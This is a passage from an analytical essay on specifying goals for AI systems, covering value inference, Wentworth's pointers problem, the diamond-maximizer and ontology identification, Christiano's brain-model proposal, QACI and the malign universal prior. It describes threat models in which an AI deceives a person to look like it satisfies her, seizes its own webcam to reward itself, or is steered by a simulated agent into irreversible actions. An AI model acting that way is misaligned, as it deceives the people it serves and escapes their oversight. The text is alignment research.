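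The program could ask Ana which of her actions were mistakes instead of listing them, since her judgement is somewhere in her brain too. But Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. The program would therefore have to specify how to ask her.

Recent work shows how much can depend on the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who acts badly at first and improves with practice. In one version the person has "no regret", meaning their average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. In another, their behaviour approaches a pattern in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The researchers prove that some methods of inferring the reward work under these assumptions and that in other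 cases no guarantee is possible. If Ana gradually stopped buying whatever was by the till, her later choices would reveal that she likes dark chocolate. The assumption that she improves also rules out the reversed pair, under which she would be getting steadily worse, but it can't help with a mistake she never learns to avoid.

Other errors arise when an AI confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Someone who works hard for money might value only what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which people judge situations partly by what they lead to, and a standard reward learning method confuses those judgments with the reward itself. Even slight confusion between the two produced severely misaligned behaviour in that example, but the paper does not establish how often this would happen.

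An extraction procedure also has to handle cases that never came up, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the value generalization problem. A person can communicate only some of their values through behaviour, and most values depend heavily on context, so no simple principle seems to extend the known values to the rest. A procedure might get every observed entry in the table of Ana's choices right and still have no good way to fill in the others.

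### Wanting things that exist only in one's own model

Inferring wants from behaviour also requires knowing what the person believes. If Ana drinks from a poisoned glass, she may want to die or she may think it contains water. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats behaviour as only partly determining both an agent's picture of the world and its reward.

The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks the difficulty goes beyond finding out what people believe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that human values are about *latent variables*, which a person infers rather than observes directly. Ana's eyes receive light, but she cares about trees, houses and other people, which exist as variables in her own model of the world. She wants her friend to be happy, not just to look happy. She may also care about the happiness of people she will never meet. Her choices can't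 affect them, so even a perfect record of her actions would not show how much she cares.

It therefore isn't obvious what the input to Ana's values should be. It can't be her estimate of how things are, because then an AI could satisfy her by deceiving her. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The input also can't be the raw physical state, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. People also care about some things that don't exist. If Ana wants ghosts to be happy, her wish doesn't refer to anything in the physical state.

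Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts Ana's model will make her mistakes about the world, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what she cares about. The problem arises even if Ana is perfectly rational and the AI knows exactly how she weighs one thing against another, so it is separate from Mindermann and Armstrong's.

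In the bound, the extraction procedure has to contain another translation, from physics into Ana's concepts. Kosoy and Appel consider such a mapping and call it essentially a bridge rule, with the same problems. They propose attaching value to computations instead of physical states. An AI that wanted diamonds would then value certain simulations of the physics that defines diamonds, wherever in the universe they run. This avoids translating every physical theory separately, but someone still has to write down the right computation. Kosoy and Appel also admit that their approach seems to put odd constraints on what an agent can value.

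A result from 2025 identifies some concepts that do translate. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

1. Once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
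2. Either part is enough by itself to determine the variable.

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so we can find it from either one. Once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable the other agent could use to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Any such variable must contain all the information the two parts share, which in the gas includes the temperature.

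They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. The other agent might use X₁ as its explanation, and its model would then lack any variable that X₁ doesn't determine. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, and in simple exact cases a short routine could work it out from the two models. The extraction procedure would then mainly have to specify the right variable in Ana's model. But the theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions, and natural latents don't always exist. "Tree" may be close to a natural latent, since many parts of a tree show what it is. The happiness of someone who hides it well probably isn't one, because their face doesn't reveal it.

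*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes a more practical approach, looking for a linear translation from the features inside an AI to the features that humans use. It points to sparse autoencoders, which already extract human-interpretable features from AI models in this way. However, it assumes the translation is exact for a sufficiently capable AI. That may be reasonable for trees and cars, but no translation can find a referent for Ana's ghosts. The extraction procedure would need a rule for cases where something she cares about turns out not to exist, and Ana may never have considered what that rule should be.

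## Naming a world state, and giving a rule that ranks states

A goal doesn't have to go through anyone's mind. It can also concern the state of the world directly. Suppose Ana wants a robot to deal with her untidy study. She could give it any of these instructions:

- Put every particle in the room in the position given on this list.
- Put the room back as it was at noon last Monday.
- Make the room as tidy as possible.

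Three kinds of instruction might each produce a tidy study, but their description lengths differ enormously. A list names one exact state of the room. "As it was at noon last Monday" is a pointer to a state. Tidiness is a *criterion*, a rule that scores or ranks states without naming any one of them.

### Listing an exact state

A cubic metre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. Its entropy is about 34 bits per molecule, so listing the molecules' positions and motions would take nearly 10²⁷ bits.

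In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter within our horizon could hold at most about 10⁹⁰ bits. He defined a system's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available to it, given its energy and volume. That number would be greatest if all the matter turned into radiation, so he calculated the entropy of that radiation. Including gravity raises the estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, assuming that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area. Lloyd warned that an accurate figure that includes gravity will require a full quantum theory of gravity.

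By the counting argument, at least half of the states Lloyd counts take about 10⁹⁰ bits to describe, more than 10⁸⁴ times the length of Hutter's 160,000-bit program for the laws. A few states may have far shorter descriptions, such as one that repeats a single crystal pattern everywhere. Our universe's actual state may also have one, because the laws produced it from an initial condition that may have been simple. But a state that someone invents, with particular people living in particular houses, has no such history to shorten its description.

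Ana doesn't care where each molecule of air is, so nearly all the bits in an exact list would also be irrelevant to her. Those bits only distinguish one state she would accept as tidy from the others.

An exact list also provides no way to rank failures, so a robot that misplaces one molecule fails just as much as one that burns the house down. Preferring the first outcome requires a rule for measuring how far a state is from the listed one, and that rule is already a criterion.

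### Restoring a past state

The instruction to restore the room is much shorter. In a single history without chance, a program that contains the laws can use a 330-bit address, instead of a list of 10²⁷ bits, to compute where all the air was. If chance played a part, the address also has to include the outcomes that affected the room.

However, an address can pick out only states that the laws generate. There are about 2³³⁰ such addresses, while the air in one cubic metre has about 2 to the power 10²⁷ possible arrangements, so almost none of those arrangements ever occur. If Ana's study has never been tidy, she can't show the robot a tidy study by giving it a past date. The instruction "rebuild the library as it was before the fire" picks out a definite state, but no such instruction can pick out a cure that nobody has found, because no past state contains it.

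Future states have addresses too, but those addresses are useless as goals. If the laws fix everything, the state of the study at noon next Monday still depends partly on what the robot does. A robot whose goal is to bring about whatever state the study will be in at that time therefore succeeds even if it does nothing.

Quantum branching probably produces a tidy study in some branch, but specifying one exact branch can take as many bits as listing its contents. Finding the branches that contain a tidy study would also require a criterion of tidiness.

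Specifying a goal by pointing to a person avoids this difficulty. Ana already exists, so an address can pick her out, and her preferences can rank states that have never existed. An indirect goal therefore uses an address to find a criterion, such as Ana's preferences, and then uses that criterion to choose a state.

### The winner under a short rule

The tournament in *Complexity and Intelligence*, in which 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms compete and a program prints the highest scorer, illustrates a general bound:

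K(best state) ≤ K(options) + K(criterion) + constant.

The program that proves the bound lists the options one at a time, scores each one and keeps the best so far. If two options tie, it keeps the earlier one. The constant is the length of this routine. The bound requires a finite list of options and a criterion that gives every option a score in finite time, but it doesn't limit how long the program runs.

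Yudkowsky accepts that the organisms would become more complicated, in the everyday sense, from one generation to the next. He adds that even if someone outside deliberately improved them, the winner's description need not become much longer. If the improvements followed a compact criterion of goodness, a program could include that criterion and compute the changes.

For a robot in the real world, K(options) can be much larger than K(criterion). The robot's options are the states it can produce from the room as it is now, with Ana's books and letters in it. The tidy study will still contain those books, so it may take many bits to describe. Ana's instruction only has to contain the criterion, because the information about her books and letters is already in the room.

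The bound also applies only to the top-ranked state that the program prints, not to others tied with it. If the instruction is to find a number whose sine is zero, a short program can print 0, but every other whole multiple of π also qualifies, and most of them have long descriptions. Similarly, many arrangements of the study might be equally tidy, and a robot that chose among them by chance could end up with one that has no short description.

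### When complicated values lead to a simple outcome

For a given set of options, a short criterion limits how complex the best state can be, but the best state under a long criterion can still be simple. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this point in 2010, when he distinguished the complexity of values from the complexity of the outcome they lead to.

He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this far more than about anything else. While it can't act on this wish, it behaves much like a human. But if it passed its values on to a very powerful AI, the universe would become rather simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complicated as a human's.

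A toy example shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 switches, each of which adds its own positive score when it is on. If the scores are patternless numbers of 20 binary digits, the criterion takes about 20,000 bits to describe. But the best state has every switch on, which takes only a few bits to describe and doesn't depend on the scores. If there is only enough power for 500 switches, the best state has the 500 highest-scoring switches on, and takes about 995 bits to describe. So the details of a criterion can matter a lot when resources are scarce, even if they don't matter when resources are plentiful.

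Wei Dai suspected that something similar might be true of us. Most human desires seem easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that have no limit might determine most of what happens. An AI with only those few desires might then achieve nearly everything we want. Suppose music is worth five points per unit of resources for the first ten units and nothing after that, while new lives are worth one point per unit without limit. With a million units, the best possible score is 1,000,040. An AI that ignored music would score 1,000,000, a loss of about 0.004 per cent.

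This works only if the values are added together. If the total were the music score multiplied by the score for lives, an AI that ignored music would score zero. Wei Dai mentioned this condition, and said he didn't know whether only a few human values grow in this way. He thought that underestimating the complexity of values was arguably the greater danger.

### How short "maximise diamonds" is

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses diamond as a test case because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score is the total time that atoms spend bonded this way. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, regardless of its number of neutrons. Yudkowsky's wording of the definition takes about 400 characters, or 3,200 bits as plain text.

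A program would also have to define protons, nuclei and bonds in terms of the laws, and Yudkowsky leaves the exact meaning of a bond to the reader. These definitions would lengthen the criterion, but they only have to be written once, however much diamond there is. The criterion also doesn't need an address, because it applies to diamond everywhere.

Whoever writes a rule for ranking states might be wrong about physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their AI can consider only universes made of classical atoms, and it represents each atom by a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Their rule counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, which might take one line of code.

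Our universe isn't among those the AI can consider. The simplest classical universe that matches what it sees through its webcam would contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the AI would do in practice, but no diamond in our world would count.

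Letting the AI consider every computable universe creates a different problem. Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, considers all programs that could predict its observations. Nobody has a general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program, even one that contains a perfect model of the world. The programmers could instead reward the AI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it might then take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

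One remedy is to describe diamond's structure without naming the particles. Arbital suggests searching the AI's model for a thing made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs that shares Xs with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron around it. A reader who knows chemistry will recognise the Xs, Ys and Zs as electrons, protons and neutrons, but the AI could use the description without those words. The description would still fail if the AI's model didn't represent separate objects.

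### Translating a criterion into new physics

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a more general remedy. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

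His method maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applies the original goal to the result. It chooses this map and a second one in the opposite direction so that each model predicts as accurately as possible how the other's state changes after each action and what the agent will observe.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position was split almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal therefore scored the right-hand end 1 and everywhere else 0, as most people would expect.

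De Blanc proposed a formula for carrying a goal over to new physics, so Arbital's later claim that there isn't even a candidate is too strong. But his formula covers only models with a finite number of states and unchanged sensors. He calls it ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

If a method like this worked in general, being wrong about physics would add only a limited amount to the length of the criterion. The criterion would consist of the old model, a score defined on that model and the translation method. The programmers could write all three in advance, and their total length wouldn't grow when the AI discovered new particles. The old model might even be shorter than the true laws.

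However, an author who had never heard of neutrons wouldn't have decided whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's "any number of neutrons" settles this, but he could write that only because he knew about neutrons. If nothing in the old definition favours either answer, settling the question adds one bit. Arbital compares this question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Learning how chimpanzees' brains differ from ours doesn't settle how much we should care about them.

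*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a method could find diamonds in any new model after training on a small set of human answers to factual questions. If finding them depended on human values, where did the information about those values come from? Description length limits the possible sources to the answers, the method's own assumptions (such as a preference for simple rules), and the AI's model of the world, which may include people. If none of these contains the bit needed to settle the carbon-14 case, the method can only guess.

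### Diamonds compared with a person's approval

A goal such as "whatever Ana would approve of" must also still make sense after an AI adopts a new theory of physics. The AI could ask its programmers how to reinterpret the goal, but Arbital points out that it might have trouble finding them. If it had defined them as things made of carbon atoms, it would find only quantum fields in its new model.

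A commenter on that page objects that indirect goals needn't define anyone this way. Whatever process taught the AI what a programmer is could also teach it what a programmer is under the new physics. The commenter considers hard-coded definitions a dead end even for diamonds. The objection seems right for an AI that learns its concepts from experience. But a goal written from scratch would have to include the learning process and whatever data it needs, so specifying the person through learning would still take information.

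A criterion for diamond is still likely to be shorter than one for Ana's approval. Both need the laws, or some other model of physics. For Ana, the program also needs an address, a bridge rule and a procedure for working out what she wants. A bridge rule that recognises her brain cells might have to recognise atoms first, in which case it would already contain much of the definition of diamond. With the invented figures from the previous section, pointing at Ana takes about two million bits (250 kilobytes) on top of the laws, so any criterion that adds less than that to the laws is shorter than one that depends on her approval.

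A criterion is therefore shorter when it has few parts and each part is close to something in the laws. "As much entropy as possible" might be shorter than even the diamond criterion. Each independent value added to a direct criterion makes it longer, but the pointer to Ana stays the same length however many things she cares about.

Yudkowsky uses the example to show that giving an AI a goal is hard even when the goal is simple. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano doubted that a diamond goal would be much easier to give an AI than the goals people really care about. He may be right if the main difficulty is getting an AI to pursue goals about anything beyond its own sensors, since both kinds of goal face that problem. But his doubt is about how hard the work is, not how long the program would be, and a short program can be very hard to find.

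### Why the shorter goal isn't the better one

Ana's body contains about 12 kilograms of carbon, which an AI that only wanted diamonds could use to make them. A less obviously bad criterion can fail in a similar way. In an example from Arbital, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The person objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones, so the criterion keeps getting longer.

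Arbital also argues from counting that a short criterion for everything we value is unlikely to exist. But counting shows only that most strings have no short description, and human values aren't like a random string, because they came from evolution. Arbital considers whether a very small machine could pick out human values by running evolution repeatedly until it produced a species like ours. This would take an absurd amount of computation, and the machine would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

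Simplicity is a good guide to what is true partly because observations can correct a theory that is too simple. The universal prior initially assigns a short theory a higher probability, but that probability falls if the theory makes bad predictions. Goals don't make predictions, so an AI with a goal that is too simple could learn everything there is to know without finding a reason to change it.

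Small mistakes can also matter a great deal. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of its value, for example because the missing part required someone to be conscious. Nobody has measured how common such cases are, but the diamond criterion is a small example. Yudkowsky's definition required bonds with exactly three other carbon atoms until a reader asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an AI with the original definition would have made graphite, and reading the correction would have given it no reason to stop.

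## Formal goals that point at a human, and the wrong things they may pick out

A goal that points at a person doesn't have to list what people value, but a program pursuing it will select whatever best fits the pointer, which may not be the person the goal's author meant.

### When the model of a person is the whole universe

Suppose we have a long record of Ana's answers to people's questions, and we want an AI to know how she would answer a new one. We could find the shortest program that reproduces the record and treat it as a model of Ana. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, this program will essentially be a description of the universe, in which case we would have learned nothing about Ana in particular.

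Figures from earlier sections show how this could happen. The laws, Ana's address and an invented million-bit bridge rule come to about 1.2 million bits, while Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits. A separate model of Ana that could draw on all her memories might therefore be hundreds of times longer than a program that simulates the universe and reads off what she does. Any chance events that shaped those memories would reduce the saving from using the simulation.

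The universe program prints Ana's past answers because she gives them at that address. It has no input for a new question, since nobody in the simulated history asks one. To get an answer, we would have to edit the history so that somebody asks the question, and the record doesn't determine which edit to make. One edit might change the sound that reaches Ana's ears, while another might change her brain directly and leave her convinced that she already knows the answer. Both fit the record, because neither has any effect until there is a new question.

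Christiano also considered that a much more powerful agent might be simulating the person we want to model. That agent could change the person's surroundings unnoticed and so control our model's output. He thought a different measure of complexity might solve some of these problems but saw no ready solution to all of them. For example, a limit on running time would exclude programs that simulate a universe, but the shortest program within the limit might be a crude imitation of Ana that happens to fit the record.

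### A brain with an unlimited computer

The goal that Christiano published in 2012 uses two mathematical objects. H is a model of one person's brain, and T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal and the discussion below it, explains how they define a goal:

1. Researchers record brain-imaging data from a volunteer.
2. The definition of H searches for a model that explains these data.
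3. The definition connects H to T and lets H think for as long as it needs. H could use T to build pleasant surroundings, create a community to work with, or simulate worlds like Earth.
4. The process eventually outputs a number, and the AI acts so as to make this number as large as possible.

The AI can affect the number because the people inside the process can simulate the AI, see what it does and reward it accordingly. One commenter worried that the AI might influence these people to choose a number that was easy to make large. Another answered that the process should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside were ready to deal with it.

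The imaging data locate the person by serving as a long fingerprint. If they fill a gigabyte, the goal contains eight billion bits, far more than the 2.2 million in the earlier example of an address, a bridge rule and an extraction procedure. But researchers could record a gigabyte of data, while nobody can write the 2.2-million-bit program. The data don't guarantee that H will be a usable model of the volunteer, because a program that simulates the universe and points to the scanner would also explain them. Christiano's earlier warning therefore still applies unless the search excludes such programs.

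The AI could reason about the process's likely result instead of running the process. Christiano argued that if the AI can carry out any reasoning we can, it will avoid anything we suspect the result would count as bad, such as torturing people.

A commenter tested this argument by replacing the imaging data with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition would begin with a search for the data that produced the hash and then continue as before. The goal would be the same, but an AI that couldn't reverse the hash would have no way to tell from the definition that torture is bad. Christiano suggested in his essay that the AI could use people's knowledge of each other or ask them. The commenter replied that an AI would need a usable model of people before it could do either.

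The hash wouldn't make the goal much shorter. A 256-bit hash can't distinguish more than 2²⁵⁶ files, so an exhaustive search would probably stop at a short, meaningless file with the same hash. To identify the imaging data, the hash would have to be roughly as long as the information in them. The objection still holds, because it concerns how much computation the AI needs to understand its goal.

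*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that choosing what to include in the brain model is already a value judgment. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. Using a search to find the model removes some of these choices, but someone still has to decide what to record and what surroundings to give the simulated brain.

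Even if H accurately models the right brain, the simulated volunteer's use of "I" could direct the AI to the wrong person. Another commenter pointed out that if people's values are largely selfish, the volunteer may tell the AI to look after the simulation instead of the biological human. Christiano conceded that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his views about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

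### Replacing a file and reading the answer

In 2023 Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, presented a formal goal that locates computer files instead of a brain. Its name is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Suppose Ana creates a long random file on her laptop, and a week later writes a second file. QACI asks what the second file would have contained if the first had been a question. It works in six steps:

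1. The program considers all possible universes, giving more weight to those with simple starting states.
2. In each universe, it looks for the random file using a pair of programs, f and g. Program f splits a state of the universe into the contents of the file and everything else. Program g puts the two parts back together, with any file of the same length in place of the original.
3. It uses g to replace the random file with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length.
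4. It follows the altered universe forward and looks for Ana's answer.
5. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.
6. It combines the scores from all the universes and locations according to their weights, and the AI looks for an action with a high expected score.

Ana doesn't have to solve the whole problem in a week, because her answer can call the same procedure with a new question. She could use this to pass her notes to another version of herself, who also has a week.

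Program g deals with the gap in Ana's universe model, because it specifies how to edit the history. Leake and Persson also give more weight to edits that leave the universe with a past similar to the original one. If a quantum process generated the random file, there may be a branch with an identical history up to that moment in which the process happened to generate the question instead.

Finding a file should take far fewer bits than finding a brain and translating its activity. Computer memory is a regular grid, like a camera sensor, and Ana writes down what she wants, so the program doesn't have to infer it. The program has to find four files: the question, the answer, and two large collections of observations. Ana's team makes one collection before the question and the other after it, but before starting the AI. All four searches can share information, such as how to read the laptop's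 memory. If describing how to read the memory takes 10,000 bits and each file's date and position take another 100, four separate descriptions would take 40,400 bits, but sharing reduces this to 10,400.

*Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* includes QACI among "one-shot" methods, which aim to solve alignment with a single definition that is as simple as possible. It contrasts them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people correct the AI throughout its training. In QACI the AI chooses a single action based on a fixed set of observations, so if the definition picks out the wrong file, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

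### Why a margin of twenty bits matters

The number of bits needed to locate Ana matters less than how it compares with the number needed for anything else that fits the definition. Suppose locating Ana takes 2,000,000 bits and locating a rival takes 1,999,980. The rival's description is 0.001 per cent shorter, but the universal prior gives it 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight. If Ana instead takes 20 bits fewer than her only rival, she gets nearly all the weight, however long the two descriptions are.

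If there are many rivals, their weights add up. When rival number i takes dᵢ more bits than the intended referent, the intended referent's share of the total weight is

1 / (1 + 2^(−d₁) + 2^(−d₂) + …).

A single rival that takes 20 more bits to describe than the intended referent has about a millionth of its weight. But 2²⁰ such rivals together have as much weight as the intended referent, so the margin in bits has to be large enough to offset their combined weight.

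The margin matters even more in the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson sketch. It gives a program of length L that produces its output after n steps a weight of 1/(2^L × (n + 1))², before rescaling. Each extra bit of length divides the weight by four, so a 20-bit advantage multiplies the weight by about a trillion.

A rival can change what the AI does without having most of the weight. Leake and Persson suggest that the program might average the scores. Suppose the intended referent has 99 per cent of the weight and gives action A a score of 0.950 and B a score of 0.945. A rival with the remaining 1 per cent gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. The weighted averages are 0.9405 for A and about 0.9456 for B, so the AI chooses B. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule devised by Appel, which is meant to make it harder for one set of scores to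 threaten another.

A wrong hypothesis that starts with an advantage of 1,000 bits loses it after mistakes worth about 1,000 bits. Kosoy and Appel reply that this doesn't help against a rival hypothesis that predicts everything correctly until one important moment. With an advantage of 500 bits, such a rival would still have about 10¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis at that moment, and a single mistake could cause irreversible harm.

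### Accidental mislocation

A program can pick out the wrong thing without anyone intending it to. In a fingerprint search, each extra random bit halves the expected number of accidental matches, but QACI's programs can also find a file by decoding something else.

The simplest cheat is a program f that has the contents of Ana's file built in and prints them without reading anything from the universe. Leake and Persson exclude this by requiring f to recover any file that g puts in the original's place. A slightly more elaborate cheat passes this test. Suppose the file is 1011 and the atoms in some rock happen to encode 0110. With the key 1101, f can flip the first, second and fourth digits of the rock's data to get Ana's file. Program g can substitute any other file by flipping the same digits of that file and writing the result into the rock.

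The key for a random file takes about as many bits as the file itself. If locating the real file takes 10,100 bits, a decoy for a 5,000-bit file could have a shorter description, because it needs only 5,000 bits for the key and perhaps a hundred to locate a suitable rock. With a million-bit file, the real location would have a far shorter description than the decoy. A fairly short file could be enough for uniqueness among the places in the universe, but for QACI the file also has to be longer than the description of its location.

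The answer needs different protection, because nobody knows in advance what Ana will write. If any data of the right length counted as an answer, the program could read one from almost anywhere in the future. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature, a long string computed from the answer and the question together. Without this or a similar check, the program couldn't distinguish Ana's answer from random data, though a commenter on their post saw no purpose for it. Random data has only a 2^(−s) chance of carrying the right s-bit signature.

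However, f could read arbitrary data and compute the signature itself. The formula for the signature is meant to take many steps to compute, and QACI divides the weight of f and g by their combined running time, which penalizes this trick. But the penalty may be small. People in the altered history have to compute the signature too, so it can't take an impossible number of steps. If it takes 2⁶⁰ steps, it reduces the weight by no more than about 60 extra bits of description length would, and by less if extracting a file from a full state of the universe already takes longer. Leake and Persson say they might later find a formal way to check that none of f, g and the AI computes the signature.

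They also rescale the weights of the answers found for each question location, so that a location doesn't lose weight just because its answer is hard to find. But if Ana falls ill and never answers, the only answers left would be accidental ones, and rescaling would give them all of that location's weight.

Kosoy and Appel describe another kind of accidental rival, the true hypothesis with an added exception. "Every pixel of the camera is black" is simple to state in terms of what the camera records, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens is only slightly longer than the true one. An AI might therefore take it seriously, but covering the camera with a towel shouldn't make an AI uncertain about physics. Similarly, a model could match all of Ana's recorded answers and differ from her only on questions longer than any in the record.

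### Deliberate imitation

An imitator who knows the tests can try to pass them. The easiest way is to copy the fingerprint, which works however long the fingerprint is. Anyone who obtains Ana's random file could give an actor a copy and have the actor write signed answers.

QACI uses conditions on time and causation to stop attackers from capturing the search with their own copies of the file. Among the states of the universe in which f finds the file, it keeps those closest in time to its starting point. It also requires the answer to come after the altered question, and the second collection of observations to come after the original one. Copies made years after the AI starts should therefore get no weight, even if they fill the galaxy.

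These conditions depend on the order of events within one universe, so they don't exclude a simulation in another universe that reproduces the first observations, the question and the later observations in the right order. Inside the simulation, the imitator's copy of the file is the earliest one.

Kosoy and Appel explain why an AI might take such a simulation for reality. They imagine an AI called Kappa, deployed in our universe, and a superintelligent agent called Mu in a purely hypothetical one:

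1. Mu wants to affect our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings in detail.
2. Kappa can't tell from its observations whether it is in our universe or in Mu's simulation.
3. Mu arranges the simulation so that its bridge rule is very short, for example by storing Kappa's camera images in a simple format at an easily described place.
4. The simulation hypothesis then has a shorter description, and Kappa becomes almost certain that it is true.
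5. At a moment of Mu's choosing, the simulation begins to differ from our universe in a way that leads Kappa to take an irreversible action that benefits Mu.

Mu doesn't have to exist. Kappa only has to consider the hypothesis and work out what Mu would want. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this requires Kappa to predict Mu's motives in some detail, so an AI with no detailed idea of who might live in other universes wouldn't be vulnerable in this way. They think a sufficiently capable AI could develop such ideas.

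Since Kosoy and Appel expect a bridge rule to take more bits than the laws, a simulator could save many bits by shortening it. Suppose reading Kappa's camera takes 20,000 bits in our universe and 1,000 in Mu's. Mu's hypothesis would then be shorter overall even if its laws took 18,000 more bits than ours. That hypothesis also has to include the bits needed to find Kappa's simulation among everything else Mu runs.

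Leake and Persson are aware of this danger. They consider asking for scores of whole worlds instead of actions, so that the AI might ignore "hijacked" simulations in which it can't affect much of the future. But they don't know how to make this work, and they aren't sure it would help.

### Agents inside the universal prior

In 2016 Christiano made a more general argument about agents who might influence the universal prior. Some programs that fit the data simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants. If such a program is the shortest one that fits Ana's brain scans, its inhabitants might determine how "Ana" answers new questions.

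Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how this could work. A program that predicts our data has to specify a universe and an *output channel*, a rule for which part of that universe to print. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with simple rules, the output channel might be one cell sampled at a fixed frequency. If the universe contains life, its inhabitants may eventually control many of the places that a short rule could pick out. They could then print exactly what we have observed so far, followed by a false prediction that leads us to do what they want.

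For this to succeed, the inhabitants have to choose whose predictions to corrupt. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like"* describes how they might do this. They would sample possible civilisations, find the data to which those civilisations apply the universal prior, and concentrate on cases where corrupting the predictions would be most valuable. They would also favour civilisations whose version of the prior gave the inhabitants' own universe a high weight.

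Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the honest hypothesis needs 1,000 bits beyond the laws to read a camera on Earth. A rival universe has laws of the same length and an output channel that takes 50 bits to specify. Its inhabitants control one in a thousand such channels, which adds 10 bits, and they divide their efforts equally among 2⁸⁰ possible targets, which adds 80. The rival therefore needs 140 bits beyond the laws, 860 fewer than the honest hypothesis. This advantage would disappear if the inhabitants had to divide their efforts among 2⁹⁴⁰ targets.

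A sceptic can reply that the honest hypothesis could use the same shortcut. If the rule "data on which important decisions depend" reduces the possible targets to 2⁸⁰, an honest program could search for such data and print one example accurately. It would then take about 80 bits plus the length of a routine that recognises important decisions. A defender of Christiano's argument would answer that the rival program doesn't need this routine, because its inhabitants work out what is important. The disagreement is about whether the routine takes more bits than the rival needs for a simple output channel and for the fraction of channels that its inhabitants control. Nobody has estimated either length precisely.

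Sceptics also doubt that the inhabitants could learn which channel anyone is reading. Inhabitants who know nothing about this can only guess, and most of their messages will go unread. They can still spread their efforts across many simple channels, so ignorance reduces their influence but doesn't necessarily remove it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so a program's inhabitants can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. But Christiano's argument requires them to find out where others use the prior to make important decisions, and it isn't clear what this would mean if nobody inside a computable universe can use it.

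This is a good objection to the literal argument, but a real AI couldn't use the exact prior either. It would use an approximation, which the inhabitants of a simulated universe might be able to compute. An approximation with limited computing power might never run a program long enough for a civilisation to develop inside it, but an AI could still reason about such civilisations without simulating them, as Kappa does about Mu. So a limit on running time weakens the argument considerably but doesn't completely settle the matter.

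### What more observations can do

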